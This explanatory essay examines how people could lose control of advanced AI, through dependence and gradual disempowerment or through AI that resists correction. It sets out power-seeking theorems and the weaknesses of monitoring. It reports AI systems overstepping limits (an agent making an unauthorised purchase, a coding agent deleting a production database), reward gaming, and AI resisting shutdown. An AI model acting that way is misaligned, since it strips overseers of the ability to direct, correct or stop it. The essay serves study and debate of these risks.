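# Whether advanced AI could escape human control, and whether adapting to it is enough

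## What it means to control a technology

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that people become unable to direct or stop AI systems. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. It has become more pressing because general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, has spread so fast. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke publicly of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing).

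Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to escape human control and how bad the consequences could be. Some find human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A second dispute is about whether to let the technology spread and change society to cope with it, or to hold back the most dangerous capabilities. Both disputes depend on what "control" means, but participants seldom define it.

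### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, even if they want it to happen. Success by luck does not count either, so someone who wins the lottery was not in control of the result.

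Achieving a goal reliably takes a feedback loop. Someone sets the goal, something observes the current state, someone or something decides what to do about any difference from the goal, and an action follows. The next observation then takes in the effect of that action. Chin and colleagues call the three steps after goal-setting sensing, decision-making and intervention. They build on cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things, which Wiener founded in the 1940s.

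An office thermostat is a standard example of control. The people who run the building want the rooms within two degrees of 20°C. The thermostat measures the air temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off. Even with a technology this simple, people can lose control of the room's temperature in many ways. A sensor above a radiator can read 20°C while the rest of the room is cold. A sensor that works perfectly is no better if it takes only one reading a year. If the switch is wired backwards, the heating comes on when the room is hot, and accurate readings make the problem worse. Even when the measurement and the decision are both correct, the room can stay cold because the boiler is too small for a blizzard, or because someone has set a large boiler never to run at full power.

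Control can also fail because the goal no longer suits people's needs. Suppose the landlord locks the dial at 20 degrees, and the tenants then decide to use the room as a cold store for flowers. The flowers wilt even though every part of the loop works. Chin and colleagues therefore include the ability to reset goals in what control requires. People who can no longer revise a system's purpose have lost something important, even if the system runs without a fault.

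The locked dial also illustrates their point that control always belongs to somebody in particular and exists at a particular level. The landlord has control of the dial, but the tenants don't. With AI, a user may fail to get a chatbot to do what he asks while its developer can still rewrite or withdraw the model. A clerk may lose control of a task while the firm keeps control of its business. So "humanity has lost control of AI" is a much stronger claim than "somebody has lost control of an AI", and evidence for the weaker claim does not support the stronger one without further argument.

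One might object that a thermostat is too easy a case, since a technology that a whole society uses is nothing like a heated room. Chin and colleagues discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a political system or a public debate but cannot command it. Others have argued that we never had control of AI, and so have none to lose. The reply to Watson and Brezovec is that observing a system, shaping its conditions and observing it again is very close to what a control loop does. A delivery company sets routes, schedules and bonuses without steering the vans itself, and most of the parcels arrive. This reply seems right, but control this loose comes in degrees, and there may be no single moment when it is lost.

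### How much has to go wrong

Policymakers and AI researchers mostly use "loss of control" to mean losing control of the AI, which is narrower than failing to get what one wants. On the wider view of Chin and colleagues, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its own work, even though no AI has gained any. The narrower definition would not count this as a loss of control.

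In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues set two conditions for loss of control: at least one general-purpose AI system is operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The first condition excludes a system directed by a criminal, which is misuse, and a system that is outside its user's control but that its developer can still switch off. The second excludes ordinary malfunctions.

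Two other definitions of loss of control differ on how hard recovery must be, but like the first, neither strictly requires it to be impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a non-binding companion to its AI Act, describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss need not last under this wording, and recovery may even be easy. The Singapore Consensus is a set of research priorities that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up around a meeting of scientists, companies and officials in May 2026. It sets a much higher bar, requiring that AI systems operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control", though an unclear path could still exist.

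Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the EU wording, read literally, covers things that already happen. OpenAI's agent Operator, a program that carries out tasks on the web, once made a purchase without asking the user, who had told it only to find the cheapest option. The user could not reliably direct the agent, so on the literal reading he had lost control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code treats loss of control as a risk with significant effects on the whole EU market. They also noticed that the "no clear path" wording in the 2025 edition of the safety report left it unclear whether a case counts as loss of control if recovery is possible but very costly. The main text of the 2026 edition includes such cases, but the glossary still has the older phrase.

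Stix and colleagues prefer to speak of degrees, and they place events on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is under way. Interrupting it includes both stopping the AI from doing anything further and halting any process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which is a separate job from standing the fallen ones back up.

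Events low on both scales are called deviation. For example, a coding system wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI locks human administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports nearly stop working. People take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance and slowly recover. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. Human extinction is the example, since it would leave nobody to regain control.

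The three names are more useful than the measurements behind them. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, adapting a threshold the US government once used for national-level events. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded losses and the other four ended in extinction. Because none fell below the line, the team inferred that writers on loss of control do not have small mishaps in mind. The inference is fair, though 12 cases are limited evidence for it.

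A bigger weakness is that the same dollar figure stands in for both severity and persistence, so the graph cannot show a harm that is high in one and low in the other. A program that copied itself from machine to machine and survived every attempt to delete it, but did hardly any damage, would be very persistent and not at all severe. A nationwide power cut lasting an hour would be severe but not persistent. Persistence may well matter more for the choice between adapting to AI and restraining it, because a society can correct its mistakes only if the harm stops at some point and leaves people able to act.

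### Passive and active loss of control

The control loop can break because people stop taking part in it or because something works against them. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee those decisions or take them back, even though no AI resists them. The House of Lords Library gives the usual reasons: the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, people trust automated answers too much, or competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. An office building manager who has not looked at the heating for ten years and no longer knows how to run the boiler by hand has lost control in this way.

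In active loss of control, an AI system acts to get around or oppose human oversight. It might supply false information, conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown. A thermostat that behaved this way would report 20 degrees whatever the temperature was, and its off switch would not work. People could cause this deliberately by building a system that is hard to control, either to harm others or to protect the system from interference. The more common concern is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

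Authors differ on whether both kinds belong under one heading. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues include both and add that people may release highly autonomous systems on purpose. The safety report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, while a separate chapter on human autonomy discusses over-reliance on AI. Readers who see the claim that AI systems cannot yet cause a loss of control should therefore check which kind the author means, because overseers can stop paying attention even when an AI is too weak to defeat them.

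### Control and alignment

Misalignment is easily confused with loss of control, partly because many accounts of losing control begin with a misaligned system. Alignment means that what a system tends to do fits what people intend, while control means that people can monitor the system and intervene when they need to. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has a separate team for each. Its control team designs procedures to stop AI systems from undermining human control, for instance by having AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour for humans to audit. Its alignment team funds research into methods that reward the desired behaviour.

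A misaligned system can still be under control. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, although its developers wanted it to fetch the coin. The agent was misaligned but harmless, because the researchers could see the mistake and end the run at any time.

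Conversely, a system could do exactly what people want even though nobody could stop it. People might live with it happily until they changed their minds, and then they would be like the tenants with the locked dial. Stix and colleagues also argue that even a complete solution to the alignment problem would leave what they call pure malfunctions, which could cause a loss of control without any misaligned aim. Good alignment makes it less likely that people will need to intervene, but it does not give them the means to do so.

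### Restraint and adaptation

A society faced with a dangerous technology can act on the technology or on itself. In climate policy, these approaches are called mitigation, which cuts the emissions that warm the planet, and adaptation, which adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway. Countries do both, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimates that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

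In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to AI. The counterpart of mitigation is restraint, which limits the AI capabilities that developers create or the people who get them. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures "capability-modifying interventions", and they include more than bans and pauses. A company practises restraint when it declines to build a system with some dangerous ability, releases a system to a few users first, or trains it to refuse harmful requests. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their diffusion (their spread to more users and uses) as given, and changes other things to reduce the harm that results. In one of their examples, speed limits and public campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain without a ban on cars.

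The climate comparison suits passive loss of control fairly well, because dependence on AI grows out of habits and institutions that a society can change. It suits active loss of control less well because, unlike the sea behind a sea wall, an AI system that opposes human oversight might find ways around whatever defences people had built. A defence's success last year is then weaker evidence that it will work next year.

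In the wider debate, "avoidance" usually means restraint, in the sense of avoiding a dangerous capability altogether. Bernardi and colleagues use the word for the first step of adaptation, which is to hinder or deter harmful uses of existing AI, for example by criminalising election interference. Two people who both call for avoidance may therefore want quite different policies. "Blocking" is a less ambiguous name for this first step, which comes before defence and remedy. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to adapt "resilience".

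## Losing control through dependence

Passive loss of control can happen with a technology that has no aims of its own, and writers worried about it long before the first electronic computer.

### Early warnings

Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, proposed that machines were evolving as animals had and would one day rule the earth. The letter is partly a joke (it imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), but its test for dependence is serious. Butler urged his readers to destroy every machine immediately, and wrote that if they thought this impossible, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". In his account, machines come to rule without plotting, because people tend and improve them out of self-interest, and more and more people end up looking after them. Butler took comfort in the machines' need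 for people to build, feed and repair them, which he expected would lead them to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs.

People can depend on a technology and still direct it. A town that cannot give up its water pipes can still decide where they run and who may connect to them. The ability to give up a technology is therefore too strict a test of control.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made, because the machine may act too fast for them. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. People might eventually understand how such a machine worked, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task, when criticism was useless. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory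 programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He could have switched the factory off at any time in those six months, but he didn't know that he needed to. Wiener compared this to a patient whose muscles work perfectly but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (1954), and the American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), wrote about whole societies instead of single machines. Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods people adopt because they are the most efficient, in offices and schools as much as in factories. He argued that once efficiency settles every question, people no longer make real choices. Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their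 aims to suit the means they have. An extreme version of such views is called technological determinism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes its strong form as the idea that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change, and objects that much of history does not fit this idea.

The worry about dependence does not require determinism, only that changing course gets harder with time. David Collingridge argued that it does in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, but early on they lack the knowledge, and later they lack the ability. By the time the need for change is apparent, he wrote, change "has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018)). This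 problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that change gets harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form around it and obstruct control.

### The argument tested on older technologies

Put together, these ideas make an argument about any technology with broad reach:

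1. While a technology is new, nobody can reliably foresee the harm it will do.
2. If it is useful, people and organisations build their work around it, and changing it becomes more and more expensive.
3. Anyone who holds back, or pays for safety that rivals skip, loses out to competitors.
4. The technology comes to act faster, or on a larger scale, than people can check.
5. Therefore, by the time people know what they want to change, they can no longer change it.

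*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the conclusion but provides several test cases. One is social media, where algorithms choose what each user sees. Critics blame these algorithms for many social ills, but the research is still inconclusive years after billions of people started using social media. Here harm is even harder to foresee than Collingridge supposed, because people can still dispute it after the technology has spread.

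Railways show how a system becomes more expensive to change as more is built around it. Once tracks, wagons and stations all fit one gauge (the distance between the rails), a company can hardly change it alone. Britain needed an Act of Parliament in 1846 to settle its "gauge war". But American railways did change their tracks once there was a strong enough reason to pay for it. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and Jedlička recounts how the Union's victory hastened the move to a single standard.

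Competition did great damage in the 19th-century steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries. Companies skimped on safety because other people bore the cost of accidents and customers could not judge the risk. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, such races to cut safety end once regulation makes companies bear those costs.

The Flash Crash of 2010 is a good test of the premise about speed. US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within an hour, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. New curbs followed, including circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Circuit breakers work as fast as the trading programs, so they answer Wiener's worry. But they protect only against harms that someone can define and measure in advance, and most harms are harder to measure than a falling price.

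Aviation is the clearest case of a technology that society brought under control. Early in the 20th century, aviation companies, too, competed by neglecting safety. Today regulators can penalise any company that fails to meet safety standards, and they hold AI in aircraft to the existing standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. Giving up flying would be enormously expensive, so we are its servants by Butler's test, yet we plainly govern it. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that transport has gone better than social media because investigators can usually trace the cause of a crash, the maker's reputation suffers at once, and society has had more than a century to work out what safe transport means.

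So the conclusion does not hold for technology in general. Even after change had become expensive, societies paid for it when the harm was visible and someone was clearly responsible. The inspectors, legislators, judges and voters who responded to harm from steamboats and aeroplanes also did not rely on those technologies to think. If AI is different, it is probably because it can weaken or replace the people who would correct it.

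### What AI adds

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control by depending on AI. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. The second reason matters more but is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without them. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these systems will need people less, whereas Butler had trusted that machines would always need us. People's influence would then shrink too. This could happen without any AI resisting anyone and without a sudden leap in ability.

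**The economy.** People spend their wages on what they want, so firms do well by supplying it. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and the share of output paid to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete across nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to. Workers would then lose their wages, and with them their influence as consumers over what firms produce. Strikes would also lose their force once employers could carry on without the strikers. The early signs might be reassuring, because in their simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete.

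People could gradually lose influence over the economy while still living comfortably on investments or state payments. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people would be unable to afford necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Governments have needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, and Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, trace much of modern political representation to that need. A ruler who wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator relies on police officers, who may refuse an order. A government that funded itself by taxing AI companies and policed the streets with AI would need much less from the public. It could also detect unrest early enough to stop a protest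 before it grew. Laws might become so complex that citizens needed an AI system to explain their rights.

The closest real parallel is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its people, and tends to be less answerable to them. The parallel is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. But every oil state still has to recruit human soldiers and officials, and a heavily automated state might not, so the real cases may understate the problem.

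Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. Until now ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited its harm. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what circulates, a harmful idea could survive without human believers. People slowly learned to distrust spam, but new ideas might arrive too quickly for them to do the same.

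The paper's early example is "Sydney", a hostile and emotionally unstable character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. What users and journalists wrote about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it. The example shows that a cultural pattern can pass from model to model and that developers can interrupt it when they notice. The paper has less evidence for its case about culture than for its other two.

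**How these systems weaken each other.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which these systems might keep each other in check, as when voters make the state regulate firms, can carry harmful influence just as well. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depends on them for its revenue. If they ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI media, it gains power over what they read and hear. If they give voters more direct power over the state, the opinions those media have encouraged will influence it more. This is the paper's most original contribution,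 because it gives a reason why the systems that usually correct problems might fail together.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička doubts that people would lose influence this way, or at least that they would lose it without resistance. He complains that in such scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and people just look on. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms, and farm labourers later attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a union of film and television writers, went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. AI often displaces skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.

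This is a good objection to any account of a smooth loss of control, but it shows only that people resist, not that they succeed. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to stop needing people. Resistance therefore has its best chance while human work is still hard to replace, which is also when the harm is hardest to see. Countries could take different paths, but one that held back on AI for its citizens' sake might become poorer and weaker than rivals whose citizens had less say.

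*Gradual Disempowerment* also faces a nearly opposite criticism. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the argument assumes institutions initially serve people well enough for correction to work. If public understanding has already deteriorated, society may be unable to recognise the problem or coordinate a response, and proposals that rely on today's institutions are weaker than they appear.

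The claim that disempowerment would be permanent needs the most support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that dependence need not lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people have irreversibly lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Kulveit and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect human influence to shrink, but fewer reasons to think it could never recover. The strongest is that an automated security force could prevent any uprising, but this assumes that police and armies have already stopped relying on people. Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention is possible today, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

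### How delegation looks from inside

Firms are likely to hand over decisions to AI because their rivals do. A company that keeps close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that does not, and it may lose its customers before its caution brings any benefit. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Those skills can then disappear before AI is ready to replace them, which gives everyone another reason to continue with it.

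People may still hold every job while this happens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work departs from human values, important parts of the economy could drift away from those values while people remain nominally responsible. To judge whether deference to AI is harmful, the study considers whether it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own.

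Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to decide benefit claims, and the system gets 0.5% of them wrong. To oversee it, twenty reviewers each check 50 randomly chosen decisions a day, and they recognise every error in the decisions they check. The system makes 10,000 decisions a day at first, and 100,000 after the agency extends it to other benefits.

| Decisions a day | Errors | Decisions checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
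|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | about 5 | about 45 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 1,000 | about 5 | about 495 |

The reviewers still catch 5 errors a day, because they still check 1,000 decisions and 0.5% of those are wrong. A director who read only their monthly figures would see the same error rate as before the expansion and a team meeting its targets, even though the number of uncorrected mistakes had risen elevenfold. To go back to checking one decision in ten, the agency would need 180 more reviewers, and even then about 450 errors a day would get through.

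The obvious remedy is to have a second AI system pick out suspicious decisions for the reviewers. Suppose it selects 1,000 a day, including 300 of the 500 errors. The reviewers now catch 300 errors instead of 5, so the second system is well worth using. But they see only the decisions it selects. To learn about the 200 errors it misses, they must also check some of the decisions it passed as sound. If they move 200 of their daily checks to those, they will find about two errors in a five-day week. If the second system got worse and missed 400 errors a day, they would find about four. But even if it had not changed, they would find four or more by chance about one week in seven, so they might need months to be confident that it had got worse.

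*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparable arrangement for AI agents that write software at companies developing AI. It describes a typical company, pieced together from what developers have published, so its findings may not match practice at any one firm. There, automated monitors flag suspicious activity, other software filters and summarises the flags, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. The paper questions whether reviewers can keep pace with the volume of changes, and whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for agents that act quickly. At the invented agency, a system running day and night would make about 2,000 decisions in that half-hour.

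They also found that reviewers judge each change to the software separately, so the review doesn't cover the combined effect of many small, individually acceptable changes. The published rules name someone with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but no one with the authority to reduce it. Such a person may exist without appearing in the documents. If not, nobody at the company is responsible for reducing deployment, so it may not happen when it should.

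Withdrawing the system gets harder as it grows. Suppose a caseworker at the agency can decide 25 claims a day by hand. Before automation, 400 caseworkers could handle all 10,000 daily claims. Going back to manual work after the expansion would take 4,000 caseworkers, and many of the original 400 will have retired or found other jobs. The director can still turn the system off, but claimants would go unpaid while the agency hired and trained people. Regaining control has become extremely costly even though no AI has resisted anyone. The agency has lost control here, but humanity has not, because a legislature could still pay for the caseworkers unless its own ministries had come to depend on AI in the same way.

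Armies face more pressure than companies to depend on AI, because a state that falls behind may lose a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink in steps too subtle to detect until people have already ceded authority. It suggests following the same military systems over long periods to detect this loss sooner. Wiener described another problem in 1960. Nobody can train a machine on enough real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

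### The reply that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they still expect it to transform society. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability turns into power by itself. People decide which accounts a system can use, how much money it can spend and which decisions it can make alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor think these choices are the right place to prevent a loss of control.

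Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to have time to adapt. Researchers can invent a method in a year, but someone must then build products with it, and organisations must change how they work before it makes much difference. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor found that progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

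One of their examples shows why caution is sensible. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of what the benefits example shows about oversight. They write that if a human must approve every decision, either the human becomes a "rubber stamp" or the system loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer regular audits, automatic cut-offs, strict limits on what a system can access, and designs that make its actions reversible. For example, the benefits agency could halt its system whenever refusals rose by a fifth in a day, and keep every refusal provisional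 for a month. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that controlling AI in these ways will make up a growing share of human work.

They expect market pressure to help keep AI under control, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying. Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber, known for a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They conclude that the danger acts as "a natural check against ceding too much control", and they want governments to strengthen society's resilience instead of restricting who may have AI.

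### Answers to the reply

Slow diffusion is a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden takeover, since Kulveit and colleagues assume gradual change from the start. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Time helps if people use it to learn and build institutions, as they did with aviation, but it helps much less if they use it to get used to the technology, dismantle the alternatives and forget how to manage without it.

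The commercial check depends on who is harmed by mistakes. A car company suffers after a crash, but when a benefits agency wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant suffers and may never discover that the decision was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this, and say that some uses of AI will resemble social media more than transport. They look to regulation to fill the gap, which is reasonable as long as regulators remain independent and well informed. But this again raises the question of whether AI will weaken the state's own reasons and ability to act.

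It is also unclear how much would remain for people to decide. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* discusses remarks by Narayanan that seem to foresee AI making most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. It also raises the question of what work people will move to next, as they moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify what AI should do and supervise how it does it. That could be real control, but only if the supervisors understand the work well enough to tell when it has gone wrong and have the authority to stop it.

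Usage figures are limited evidence of dependence because they don't measure how much people delegate to AI. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then. Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym counts as a user, but the benefits system could decide 100,000 claims a day without adding a single user. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised.

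In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the coding agents Carlucci and colleagues described in 2026, which can change their developers' own software and infrastructure, potentially including the systems that train and test later models. People ordinarily still review the code before it goes into use, so developers have not given up control, but they have delegated a good deal of consequential work without waiting decades.

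The evidence for or against the normal-technology view is how people deploy AI and whether they can still withdraw it once they depend on it. Whether new models impress or disappoint does not by itself refute or confirm it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the view's proponents found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people.

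The essay leaves out military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. This is a large omission for an argument about control, because in military settings customers cannot take their business elsewhere, outsiders may never hear of failures, and a rival's progress gives armies a constant reason to delegate more to AI. Human refusal has also mattered most in armies, because a soldier can decline to fire on a crowd.

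## Losing control to an AI that resists correction

Active loss of control, unlike dependence, requires an AI system that resists correction. In a 1951 radio talk quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought people should feel humbled even if this worked. In 1965 I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines builds an even better one, and so on. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later writers have tried to explain why it might not be docile.

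### From training to resistance

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The system attempts tasks, the developers or another program score the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting system did well in training, but several different aims could produce the same good scores.

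Sometimes the score is wrong. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct score, like the agent that went to the coin's old position. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests in places with plenty of keys. *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, points out that misinformed trainers will also sometimes penalise an accurate answer and reward one that deceived them.

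The usual explanation for why a system with a slightly wrong aim would resist correction is that some things, called instrumental goals, are worth having whatever one's aim is. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is one of them, and Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. Even an agent with no fear of death has a reason to avoid being switched off if it has a task it cannot finish once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Money and computing power are also useful for nearly every task. So is preventing changes to one's aims, because an agent built to collect stamps will collect fewer of them if someone retrains it to collect coins.

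The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the full argument as a series of claims about the period to 2070. The first claims are that powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable to build, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The remaining claims are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that their power-seeking will grow until humanity has no power left, and that this will be a catastrophe.

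Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many aims, but he doesn't think this is enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Few people pursue great power at others' expense, and almost nobody pursues permanent control over humanity. The argument must also show that a wide range of AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would disempower everyone to gain power. Much of the theoretical work since 2019 has tried to close this gap with mathematics.

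### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known attempt is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states. In each state an agent can take certain actions, which lead to other states, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. (An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.) They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, over a range of reward functions it might have:

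POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can earn starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will choose the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3.

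The main theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and count the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. Suppose a patient agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the highest in six. In the other 18, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments of this kind, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the reassignments. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the bound to three-quarters for a small example. The proportion can be far higher when the agent has more states it can end up in. In the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it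 best to die immediately.

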